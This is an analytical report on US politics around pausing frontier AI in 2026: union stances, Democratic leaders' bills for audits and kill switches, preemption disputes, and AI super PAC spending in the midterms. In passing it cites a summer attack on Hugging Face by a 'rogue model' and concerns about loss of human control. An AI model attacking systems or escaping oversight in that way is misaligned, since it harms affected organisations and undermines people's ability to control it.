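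Hawley, a conservative Republican, wants much the same thing on AI as the Teamsters. He has said that only humans should drive cars and trucks, while Newsom, the Democratic governor of the largest state, vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks. Hawley has therefore supported the Teamsters' most important AI demand more than Newsom has. But this agreement gives Hawley no reason to go further, because the Teamsters haven't asked him for a halt.

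Trump has shown that a president can please a union on automation while promoting AI. In December 2024 he sided with the East Coast dockworkers against automated ports, saying that the savings weren't worth the harm to workers. Seven months later he published the AI Action Plan.

Both parties can compete for union voters. In the 2024 exit poll by Edison Research, union households preferred Kamala Harris to Trump by 53% to 45%, half the lead they gave Biden in 2020 (56% to 40%). Teamsters members favored Trump by about 60% to 34% in the union's own electronic poll in 2024, and the union endorsed nobody. The Democrats probably won back some union households in their 2026 landslide, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason, since so few voters of any kind call it their top issue.

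Trade policy gives Democrats a better reason to worry. Bill Clinton signed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) over the unions' objections, and Trump used it against the party in the industrial Midwest 23 years later. A labor leader quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) said AI must not become "our next NAFTA". At the 2026 convention, union leaders faulted both parties for doing too little about AI, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

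### From job loss to a halt

The argument that workers should want a halt starts from the AI companies' own forecasts. Sam Altman said in 2019 that "entire classes of jobs" would disappear for good, and Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 20%, as Mills Rodrigo recalls. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to other work. An AI that beats people at most mental tasks could do that other work too. Unions also have a reason to act early. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so a union that waits until AI can do its members' jobs will have little bargaining power.

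This is a good argument, but unions have rarely behaved that way. Several have instead accepted new technology in exchange for money or job guarantees. In 1942 the musicians' union stopped its members from making records, which it feared would replace live bands, and ended the ban when the record companies agreed to pay royalties into a fund for musicians. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers let shipping companies bring in machinery in exchange for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The East Coast dockworkers demanded a complete ban on port automation in 2024, then accepted a contract in early 2025 that allowed some automation and included job guarantees.

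Union demands in 2026 mostly follow the same pattern. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, written with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, treats bargaining as the way for workers to counter employers' power when employers deploy AI. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at a Cornell University program in Buffalo, told Bomey that many unions will support a technology that comes with training and doesn't replace jobs, but that if it does replace people, "they don't want anything to do with it." Refusing a technology at work is different, however, from asking the government to stop its development.

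The unions most exposed to job loss are not the strongest supporters of a halt. Truck drivers face machines built to replace them, yet the Teamsters ask for an operator in the cab. The unions closest to backing a halt got there at least as much because of worries about safety, patients and corporate power as because of worries about jobs. Nurses support a moratorium while insisting that AI is "nowhere near" able to replicate their expertise. Weingarten mentions workers' economic security, but she bases her call for a pause mainly on the danger that humans will lose control.

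A halt would also do little for a worker whose employer is already replacing people with today's models. It could cost that worker money, because many workers' retirement savings depend on AI companies' share prices. In September the AFT asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate the financial risks of the AI boom, partly to protect its members' pensions.

The unions' habit of bargaining may be a weaker guide to how other workers will respond to AI. Outside construction, only 5.9% of private-sector workers belonged to a union in 2025. A non-union accountant who expects to lose her job to AI has nobody to negotiate a retraining fund or a veto over new software for her. She can only ask politicians for help, so a promise to stop the next AI model may appeal to her more than to a Teamster with a contract.

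## Democratic leaders and presidential hopefuls

A law pausing AI development would need the support of the leaders who decide which bills Congress votes on, and a president willing to sign it. In August 2026 most leading Democrats wouldn't discuss a pause. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they agreed with Bernie Sanders that AI companies should "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced the idea, and about half never replied, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Only Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, answered directly, saying "A pause is fine, but then what?"

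A month later, many of the same people were calling for urgent action and mandatory rules. A few wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it.

### Obama, Jeffries and the letter to the speaker

In the week of Jacob Coxon's post, Barack Obama spoke at a private fundraiser in Manhattan with Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats. Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) relays the New York Times's account of a transcript. Obama told Jeffries that "once you are speaker", Democrats should prepare a framework for "a very public conversation" about AI. He also wanted anyone running in 2028 to have "a very clear plan". According to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), he listed safety and the protection of children, and asked where job losses would hit.

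Obama said he was not a "doomer", but Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) reported his view that AI could be "dangerous" if people didn't manage it properly. *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op* (Lyman, 2026) quotes him as saying that same month that "we can't stuff AI back in a box". This is true of models that people already use, but it is a weaker objection to a halt on models that nobody has trained yet.

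Jeffries went a little further on September 13, calling for "decisive action now" to "slow down the pace of development", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). He cited the company heads in support, though they had not asked for a halt. He added that AI would be a "high priority" when House Democrats met that Tuesday.

The day after the planned meeting, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, signed a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jeffries and his two deputies, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, then argued for this themselves. The letter was easy to sign because it committed nobody to a particular bill, but party leaders who ask for votes are doing more than expressing concern. Clark said that AI was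 "not a Republican or Democratic issue". Democrats who hope to pass a law have to talk that way, although doing so makes it harder for voters to link the issue to their party.

### Which bills would let development continue

Leading Democrats had five main proposals for frontier AI, and companies could keep building stronger models under all of them.

| Proposal | Democrats behind it | Republicans behind it | What could stop a company |
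|---|---|---|---|
| House kill switch bill, July 2026 | Ted Lieu | Nathaniel Moran | A government order to shut down or limit a model in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, summer 2026 | Lori Trahan | Jay Obernolte | In Trahan's planned revision, an order to pause a model whose developer hasn't dealt with a catastrophic risk |
| Senate testing plan, under negotiation | Amy Klobuchar | John Thune | Nothing known beyond duties to test and report |
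| Emergency switch and standards agency | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs | None named | A government order to shut down a model |
| Framework for AI safety, October 2026 | Maria Cantwell | None named | Failure to pass an independent audit, which would block release |

Cantwell's framework may matter most, because she is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January. Under it, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would write enforceable standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, including through loss of human control. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), companies should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards. Steve Bannon has asked for a similar requirement, but he wants the government, not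 an independent auditor, to approve models.

Earlier in 2026 Cantwell had co-sponsored a Republican's bill for voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), so she moved a long way in a few months. But her framework isn't yet a bill, and an aide said negotiators would have to settle the penalties. Greg Casar would ban AI that improves itself, while Cantwell wants closer review of it and reports of any "unsafe recursive self-improvement".

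Cantwell also wants foreign governments to adopt common standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that she and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on the development, testing and use of frontier AI. Such an agreement could limit development, but they asked for guardrails.

The kill switch bill came before the September alarm. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, reported on it on July 23, soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Around the start of October, Beyer of Virginia and Jacobs of California described their own version at a conference. It would add a federal agency to set standards, giving the government a role between emergencies. An emergency switch only helps if somebody notices the emergency in time, and OpenAI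 was slow to notice the Hugging Face attack.

### The quarrel over preemption

Democrats disagreed most sharply over Trahan's bill, whose June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that many Democrats considered the bill a nonstarter for that reason. Beyer and Jacobs said they disliked it because it would preempt state laws. Party leaders were also angry that Trahan had bypassed them.

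The Democrats' reluctance makes sense because they would give up laws that Democratic states have already passed, and Trump's appointees would enforce whatever replaced them. Yet a federal law could reach every developer in the country, and Republicans are unlikely to vote for one that leaves state laws alone. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, told reporters that a federal standard would have to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. Adam Thierer, a free-market technology analyst, wrote that Cantwell would get no national framework unless she took preemption seriously. Whether Democrats should accept preemption depends on how strong the federal rules are, and the June draft offered rather little.

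In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, published on December 1, Trahan (2026) announced a stronger version of the FRONTIER Act. It would have independent evaluators work inside the largest companies, require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and allow the government to order specific corrections or pause a model. She wrote that the original requirements had been "the best we could hope for" from a Republican Congress and were now only "table stakes". The essay also praises the California and New York laws on frontier AI, the kind of laws her June draft would have suspended.

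Her revision shows how the election changed what Democrats ask for. It would let officials stop a developer's models only if that developer had failed to control a serious risk, and its competitors could carry on.

Hashim and Irwin judged in October that Thune and Klobuchar were far from a deal, and Cantwell wasn't part of their talks. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would force a weak bill through between the election and January. Thune will no longer control the Senate's schedule after January, so Democrats have less reason to accept his terms.

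### Newsom, Shapiro, Moore and Hochul

Gavin Newsom, whom many Democrats expect to run for president, has the longest record on frontier AI of any governor. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based only on their size and cost, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed it.

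A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require them to hire auditors or build in a shutdown. On September 18, 2026, he ordered the state to speed up a law that provides for independent oversight and "kill switches", according to the Associated Press. Within two years of his veto, he had come to support two central parts of the bill he rejected. The hacking that summer and the polls both gave him good reason to change his mind. Companies that obey everything he has signed can still train their next models in San Francisco. His term ends in January, so his successor will have to carry out most of the order.

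The day before Newsom's order, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called for federal rules on independent oversight and transparency that "prioritize safety above all else". Taken literally, that phrase could justify a halt, but nothing else he proposed would. Shapiro has changed more visibly on data centers. In 2025 he celebrated Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on them in his state, but by August 2026 his administration was attacking "irresponsible" projects. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made a similar turn by revoking tax breaks for data centers.

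Governor Wes Moore of Maryland has welcomed and worked with the AI industry more than he has criticized it. In 2024 he signed a law that made it easier for data centers to install backup generators, and in 2025 he announced a partnership with Anthropic to use its models in state services. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) still counts him among the possible contenders. With that record, he could comfortably support safety rules, but he would have trouble explaining a demand to stop the companies he had invited in.

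Governor Kathy Hochul of New York has taken the most drastic step of any Democratic governor. In July she imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers, which was still the only statewide one in the country at the end of October, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Hochul is a moderate from Buffalo, so the policy is no longer confined to the party's left. But AI companies can build in other states during the moratorium. Hochul also signed the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to SB 53, and wants to build on it, according to Trahan.

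### Ossoff, Harris, Buttigieg and the few who want a halt

Senator Jon Ossoff, who was running for reelection in Georgia, a state Trump had won, raised AI risk at a rally. He said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation and "lead the world toward an AI treaty". Inspections wouldn't stop AI development. A treaty might, but Ossoff didn't say what it should forbid.

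In a 2023 speech in London, Harris, then vice president, argued that AI's existing harms could be existential for the people who suffered them, such as an older person who loses health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. In September 2026 she wrote that "we must responsibly slow the pace of frontier AI development" and urged Trump to seek an agreement with countries like China that would "limit the speed of its development". Her proposal goes further than audits and kill switches, but it is not a halt. An international limit answers the objection that America would be slowing down alone, but because it depends on China's consent, Harris could hold the position for years without any company having to slow down.

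Buttigieg argued in a 2025 essay that the country was underreacting to AI, focusing mostly on the economic upheaval. Lyman lists him among the Democrats who warned about AI in September. His position on what the law should do is less clear than Harris's, so he could still move either way.

Of these Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna changed his position on AI the most. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047 as a threat to innovation, but in September 2026 he told Politico's Playbook newsletter that "we need to ban self-improving AI". Among likely contenders, only he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had backed even a data center pause by August.

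Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, made the plainest call for a halt of any mainstream nominee. He said "we need to all hit pause", and the Associated Press reported that he wanted to halt frontier research. He also wanted a new regulator and a ban on AI firing weapons. He won, so Sanders should have at least one sympathetic colleague in January. Most local candidates were more cautious. At a rally in a competitive New York district, Cait Conley drew cheers for promising to ban data centers but didn't mention the wider risks of AI. Some Democrats feared the kind of spending that had helped to defeat Alex Bores.

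Presidential hopefuls also prefer to talk about technology's visible effects. Mills and Curi describe a study of 21 of them by the research firm Upswing for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that favors regulation. Between January and mid-October, their mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled, and those in press releases nearly tripled. Technology became the second most common subject in the releases, after jobs and the economy. But the releases concentrated on data centers and on banning phones in schools, so the increase is weak evidence of interest in superintelligence.

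### Why the party out of power might take the issue

Many Democratic strategists think that their party should and will claim AI as an issue because Trump hasn't. He calls the danger a hoax, so he offers worried voters nothing, and those voters don't yet trust either party. A party without the White House can promise to protect them at little political risk, because voters mostly blame the president if growth slows or China catches up. If voters come to trust that party on an issue they care about, some will vote for it.

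For *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'*, Winsor (2026) put the question to five Democratic pollsters and strategists just before the company heads spoke out. All five wanted the party to be more aggressive. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Sanders, called AI a "jump ball" that was "ripe for the taking". Alyssa Cass, who had advised Bores, thought confronting AI billionaires was the best way for Democrats to show they were against corruption. Several of the five work for progressive causes and had wanted such a fight for years, so their agreement isn't strong evidence about swing voters. Still, the hopefuls largely followed their advice that autumn, though perhaps only in what they said.

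Since the election, Democrats have gained an answer to Republicans' main argument against slowing AI development, the race with China. According to Beeton, reporting in November confirmed that the Trump administration had worked to transfer hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to parties that supplied the Chinese military. A Democrat can now say that Trump was arming China, and call for tighter chip controls and safety rules in the same speech.

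The weakness of the out-party argument is that it gives Democrats little reason to propose a halt. A Democrat whose opponent says nothing is wrong can win over worried voters by promising inspectors. A ban would attract few more voters and would be much easier for Republicans to attack. The argument therefore explains well why Cantwell, Newsom and Shapiro all settled on audits.

The presidential primary could push candidates further. If they all support audits, someone will look for a stronger position, and Sanders intends to make the others respond to his. He did this with his 2017 bill to put everyone on government health insurance. Sixteen Democratic senators co-sponsored it, and four of them later ran for president: Harris, Elizabeth Warren, Cory Booker and Kirsten Gillibrand. But Joe Biden, who opposed the idea, won the nomination, and the superintelligence ban began with far less support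 than the health insurance bill.

Democrats also risk driving Republicans away from the issue. The Associated Press cites Pew polling in which Democrats had grown more alarmed about AI over the last few years while Republicans had grown less concerned. In the conservative magazine The Federalist, Lyman treated the sudden agreement among Obama, Harris and Jeffries as a sign that the panic about AI was a political operation. If most Republicans come to agree, Democrats may own the issue but be unable to pass any legislation on it.

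### A divided party about to run Congress

Opposition is easy only for a party that can't pass laws, and from January Democrats will control the agenda in both houses. Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge politicians, especially Democrats, on whether they achieved anything on AI. The party's new members agree on little. El-Sayed won as a left-wing populist, while Adam Hamilton won in Kansas on a moderate, religious platform.

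Democrats are split on AI by more than the divide between moderates and progressives. "There is no plan," one party insider said. "It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Business-friendly Democrats tend to want milder versions of the left's proposals. Sanders wants a moratorium on data centers and a ban on advanced AI. They would instead have data center developers sign agreements that benefit the local community, and would pace the development of advanced AI. Another group would start with uncontroversial steps, such as applying the disclosure rules of California and New York nationally. Some have adopted the AI safety groups' requests for independent audits and tighter chip export controls. Many members are new to the subject and may simply take lobbyists' advice.

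Business-friendly Democrats have practical reasons for caution. Technology companies and their executives give millions to Democratic campaigns as well as Republican ones. California's budget relies heavily on income taxes from well-paid people, many of whom own technology shares, so any governor there would lose revenue within a year of a collapse in AI stocks. Technology shares fell sharply after the election because investors feared that Democrats would slow data center construction. A Democratic leader who seriously threatened a halt could expect a much larger fall, and voters with retirement savings would blame that leader for their losses.

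Winsor's strategists blamed the leaders' hesitation on big money, timidity, campaigns focused only on the next election, and an old habit of trusting markets. This criticism was fairer in early September than it is now, since Jeffries and Cantwell have both moved on the issue since then. But it still applies to the choice to begin with measures the industry can accept.

Trump's veto power puts Democrats under less pressure to enact a law, because they could campaign on a strong bill that he had rejected. But they would first need some Republican votes in the Senate to pass it. A bill requiring audits or a kill switch might attract enough of them, though a ban on superintelligence almost certainly wouldn't.

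The need to show results could draw Democrats away from frontier AI altogether. Irwin and colleagues argue that the party's AI laws must change how voters feel in their daily lives. A cap on what households pay for a data center's electricity would do that before 2028. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants AI companies to pay into a fund for workers they displace, and his colleague Ruben Gallego proposed a public jobs program in October. Either might have the same effect. Voters don't notice when a law prevents a catastrophe, so its sponsors would have to persuade them that one would otherwise have happened.

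## Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

By the autumn of 2026, politicians in both parties knew that taking a position on AI could bring millions of dollars in advertising for or against them. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on congressional races by November 6, according to Gage, who took the figures from Transformer's tracker. Groups that want stricter rules for AI companies spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that want looser rules spent $27.9 million. None of the big spenders campaigned for a halt to AI development.

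### The groups that want light regulation

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a large venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The group wants few rules on AI and a single federal law to override state AI laws. It has one arm for Democrats, called Think Big, and one for Republicans, called American Mission.

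Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed describes Leading the Future as a deliberate copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake raises an enormous amount of money, uses it to attack a few critics, and supports friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024, crypto groups spent about $40 million on the Ohio race in which Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, lost his seat, and other members of Congress noticed.

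By July 2026, Leading the Future's network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. It had also spent $8 million opposing Democrats, nearly all of it against one candidate, and nothing opposing Republicans. By late October, pro-AI groups as a whole had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

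Alliance for a Better Future, a smaller conservative group, bought ads for Republican Senate candidates. Innovation Council Action, another pro-AI group, promised to spend about $100 million. A promise that large can make candidates cautious before the group buys any ads. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) lists Elon Musk and the Winklevoss twins, who made their fortune in cryptocurrency, among the group's reported donors.

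Some of these donors also support Trump directly. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., his main super PAC, in 2025. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, a campaign group that opposes the big technology companies, says the industry also paid for most of his $300 million White House ballroom. A Republican who angers these people may therefore also be angering the president's donors.

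### The groups that want stricter rules

Public First was set up to counter Leading the Future, and Anthropic is its largest known donor. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. The network wants binding rules for frontier developers and thinks both parties have to support them. By July, three quarters of its spending had gone to support Democrats.

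Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the terms of the gifts bar the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million to the network's super PACs. The restriction on Anthropic's money probably matters less than it seems, because if that money pays for the nonprofit's lobbying and public education, other donors' money can go toward supporting candidates. The nonprofit doesn't have to name those donors.

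Two allied groups have narrower sources of money. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funds You Can Push Back. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street fund Dream NYC.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together belong to a different political tradition. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Its donors include AI company employees, the teachers' union AFT and the professors' union AAUP. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage says both groups believe the trouble with AI is who controls it. They mostly attack candidates instead of promoting them, and Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

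### Different totals, and the money from Meta and Musk

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* reports $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 seats as of November 3, based on White's own tracker (White, 2026). That figure is three days older than Transformer's but higher, so the two trackers must classify some committees differently. Neither figure is final, because the committees' post-election reports were not due until December 3.

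White found that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. That split makes the AI industry look more Democratic than it is. Her method seems to count an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats, and a single New York primary accounted for about $23 million. Without that race, the split would be roughly $27 million for Democrats and $29 million for Republicans.

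Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. The super PACs spent far less than that on candidates. Some of the rest paid for lobbying and ads about policy, and some is still unspent.

Both trackers cover only Congress, so they leave out most of Meta's effort. Meta set aside about $65 million for races in the states, where legislators were actually passing AI laws. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an anonymous tracker, had found $1.6 million of spending by Meta's committees by March 6, before most primaries. Leading the Future also set up a committee for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026).

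Musk's donations are harder to classify because he gives to Republicans for many reasons. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to a group supporting Nate Morris in Kentucky's Republican Senate primary, but Andy Barr won the nomination. Such gifts should not count as spending on AI, though they add to his influence over Republicans who will vote on it.

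### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The most expensive fight over AI took place in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, put support for Bores from all groups at nearly $19 million.

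Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to help defeat Bores. Much of its advertising was about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than about AI.

Bores lost despite having about twice as much outside money on his side as against him, so money did not decide the race, and his loss does not show that the industry can defeat anyone who crosses it. Lasher was a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and that kind of local connection can easily matter more in a Manhattan primary than another week of ads.

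The spending may still have worked as a warning. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send "a message to other candidates". Some Democrats feared the same treatment afterwards. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded after that day's primaries that candidates who wanted safety rules were far from silenced. Fortune (2026) had also reported in March that AI and crypto groups spent heavily in the Illinois Democratic primaries and often lost.

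The warning also hurt the industry. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a left-of-center technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. Bores lost, but the fight made him nationally known, and AI companies gained little from their spending in 35 elections.

### What the money bought in November

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about 70% of all AI super PAC spending through early November. Then they largely withdrew from close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

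Spending on safe seats rewards a group's friends and improves its record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, which boasted of backing winners in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate even though crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him.

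The AI industry's largest spending on a close general election was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future supported Darline Graham for the Senate. Estimates of its spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Rouhandeh thought Graham received so much because the industry was desperate for allies, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

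The table lists the better-documented campaign spending on candidates who reached the general election. Most of the amounts come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Candidate | Race | Main AI backer | Approximate support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $3.2–4.8 million | Lost |
| Mike Rogers (R) | Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million | Lost |
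| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas, House district 35 | Public First and other safety groups | Over $1 million | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado, House district 8 | You Can Push Back, Public First | $1.6 million, including attacks on his opponent | Won |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama, House district 2 | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Susan Collins (R) | Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Lost |
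| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana, House district 1 | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, House district 1 | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | Won |
| Ashley Hinson (R) | Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Lost |

The other Democrats Public First backed won too: Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the California AI bill that Newsom vetoed, and will now vote on federal versions of it. Two more Republicans the group backed lost, Alex Mealer in Texas and Scott Singer in Florida.

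All ten candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together in the general election lost. Nine were Republicans and one was a Democrat. Adding the two groups' targets together gives eleven, because both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

### Separating the money from the Democratic wave

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November. In a wave of that size, spending for a Democrat or against a Republican usually appears to work. Groups also target races they expect to be close, and in 2026 Democrats won most of the close races. A group that opposed vulnerable Republicans could therefore have had nearly the same record without buying any ads.

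One check is to compare the targeted Republicans with similar ones whom these groups left alone. White's review covers eight competitive Senate races that attracted AI or crypto money. Tomorrow Together attacked the Republicans in Ohio and Kansas, and both lost. Neither Tomorrow Together nor Guardrails Alliance attacked the Republicans in Iowa, Maine, Michigan, Nebraska, South Carolina and Texas, and five of those six also lost. The exception was Ricketts in Nebraska, who faced an independent.

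The difference between two out of two and five out of six is a single race. If every vulnerable Republican had a five-in-six chance of losing regardless of what these groups did, and the races were independent, the chance that all nine of the groups' Republican targets would lose is (5/6)⁹, or about 19%. A national wave moves the races together, which makes a clean sweep more likely. The record is therefore consistent with ads that changed nothing, and also with ads that moved each race by a point or two, because eight Senate races are far too few to detect an effect of that size.

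Public First's results point the same way. The network supported candidates of both parties and wanted the same kind of rules from all of them, yet its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. There is little sign that its Republicans did noticeably better than other Republicans, as they should have if voters had been rewarding support for AI safety. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the Republican supported by the safety advocates at Public First. A candidate's party predicted these results much better than which side of the AI debate paid for the ads.

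The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, may be the most informative. He was the only Democrat Guardrails Alliance targeted, and a Democratic wave can't explain his loss in an overwhelmingly Democratic district. But Gomez had beaten a fellow Democrat by less than three points in 2022, so he was vulnerable before anyone attacked him over AI.

Campaigns seem to believe that AI money can hurt the candidate who receives it. Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning big technology companies between 2020 and 2024, according to Tech Oversight, but spent an estimated $60 million on such ads in the 2026 cycle. One attacked Buckhout for receiving support from an AI super PAC. Professionals test messages like this before paying to broadcast them, so the ads are reasonable evidence that voters dislike AI money, but weaker evidence that the ads themselves decided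 any race.

Politicians will react to the results they saw, whatever effect the money actually had. Hashim expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after November. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What Republican donors would do about a halt

Several well-funded groups would oppose a Republican who called for a halt. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, whose law only requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A halt would threaten its donors' investments far more, so it would probably spend at least that much against a prominent supporter of one. Innovation Council Action and Alliance for a Better Future would have the same reason to attack. They could do so in a Republican primary, where the voters are loyal to Trump and a Democratic wave wouldn't help any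 candidate.

Republicans can attract campaign money by supporting rules for frontier AI. In July, Public First Action started a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, as Baeza Garcia reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026). A Republican who sponsors audits or a kill switch can hope for some of that money, even if the candidates who received it did badly in November. The populists around Trump might want more regulation than that, but they have no super PAC of their own to fund a campaign for it.

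Musk could change this by himself. He signed the 2023 pause letter and sided with Amodei in September 2026. But a Republican would be unwise to rely on him, because he founded an AI company shortly before the letter came out and has put far more money into building AI than into restraining it.

### What Democratic donors would do about a halt

Democrats who back a halt face much the same threat from Leading the Future, but they would survive it more easily. In a Democratic primary, candidates can present an attack by Andreessen and Brockman as a point in their own favor. The industry can still help a more moderate rival, and it has Democratic allies to protect. By late October, Representative Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat who had received more than $1 million from pro-AI groups.

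Michigan's Senate race was the closest thing to a general-election test. Abdul El-Sayed had called for a pause in AI development, and Alliance for a Better Future spent about $1 million supporting his opponent, Mike Rogers. El-Sayed won, but $1 million is a small sum in a Senate race, the year favored Democrats, and Rogers also wanted AI to slow down. The industry has not yet shown what it would do against a candidate whose proposed pause looked likely to become law.

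The party also has groups that threaten candidates who don't support AI regulation. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that in October Guardrails Action warned politicians they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation. That same day, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the super PAC was targeting members of both parties. Allied groups that punish politicians for inaction are one sign that a party is claiming an issue. In this case, a candidate could commit to the regulation Guardrails Action demanded without mentioning a halt.

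These groups would probably tolerate a halt, and some of their donors would welcome one. The AFT's president has called for a pause on dangerous frontier AI, and the AAUP has endorsed the data center moratorium. But Guardrails Alliance also depends on people who work for AI companies, some of whom would lose their jobs in a halt.

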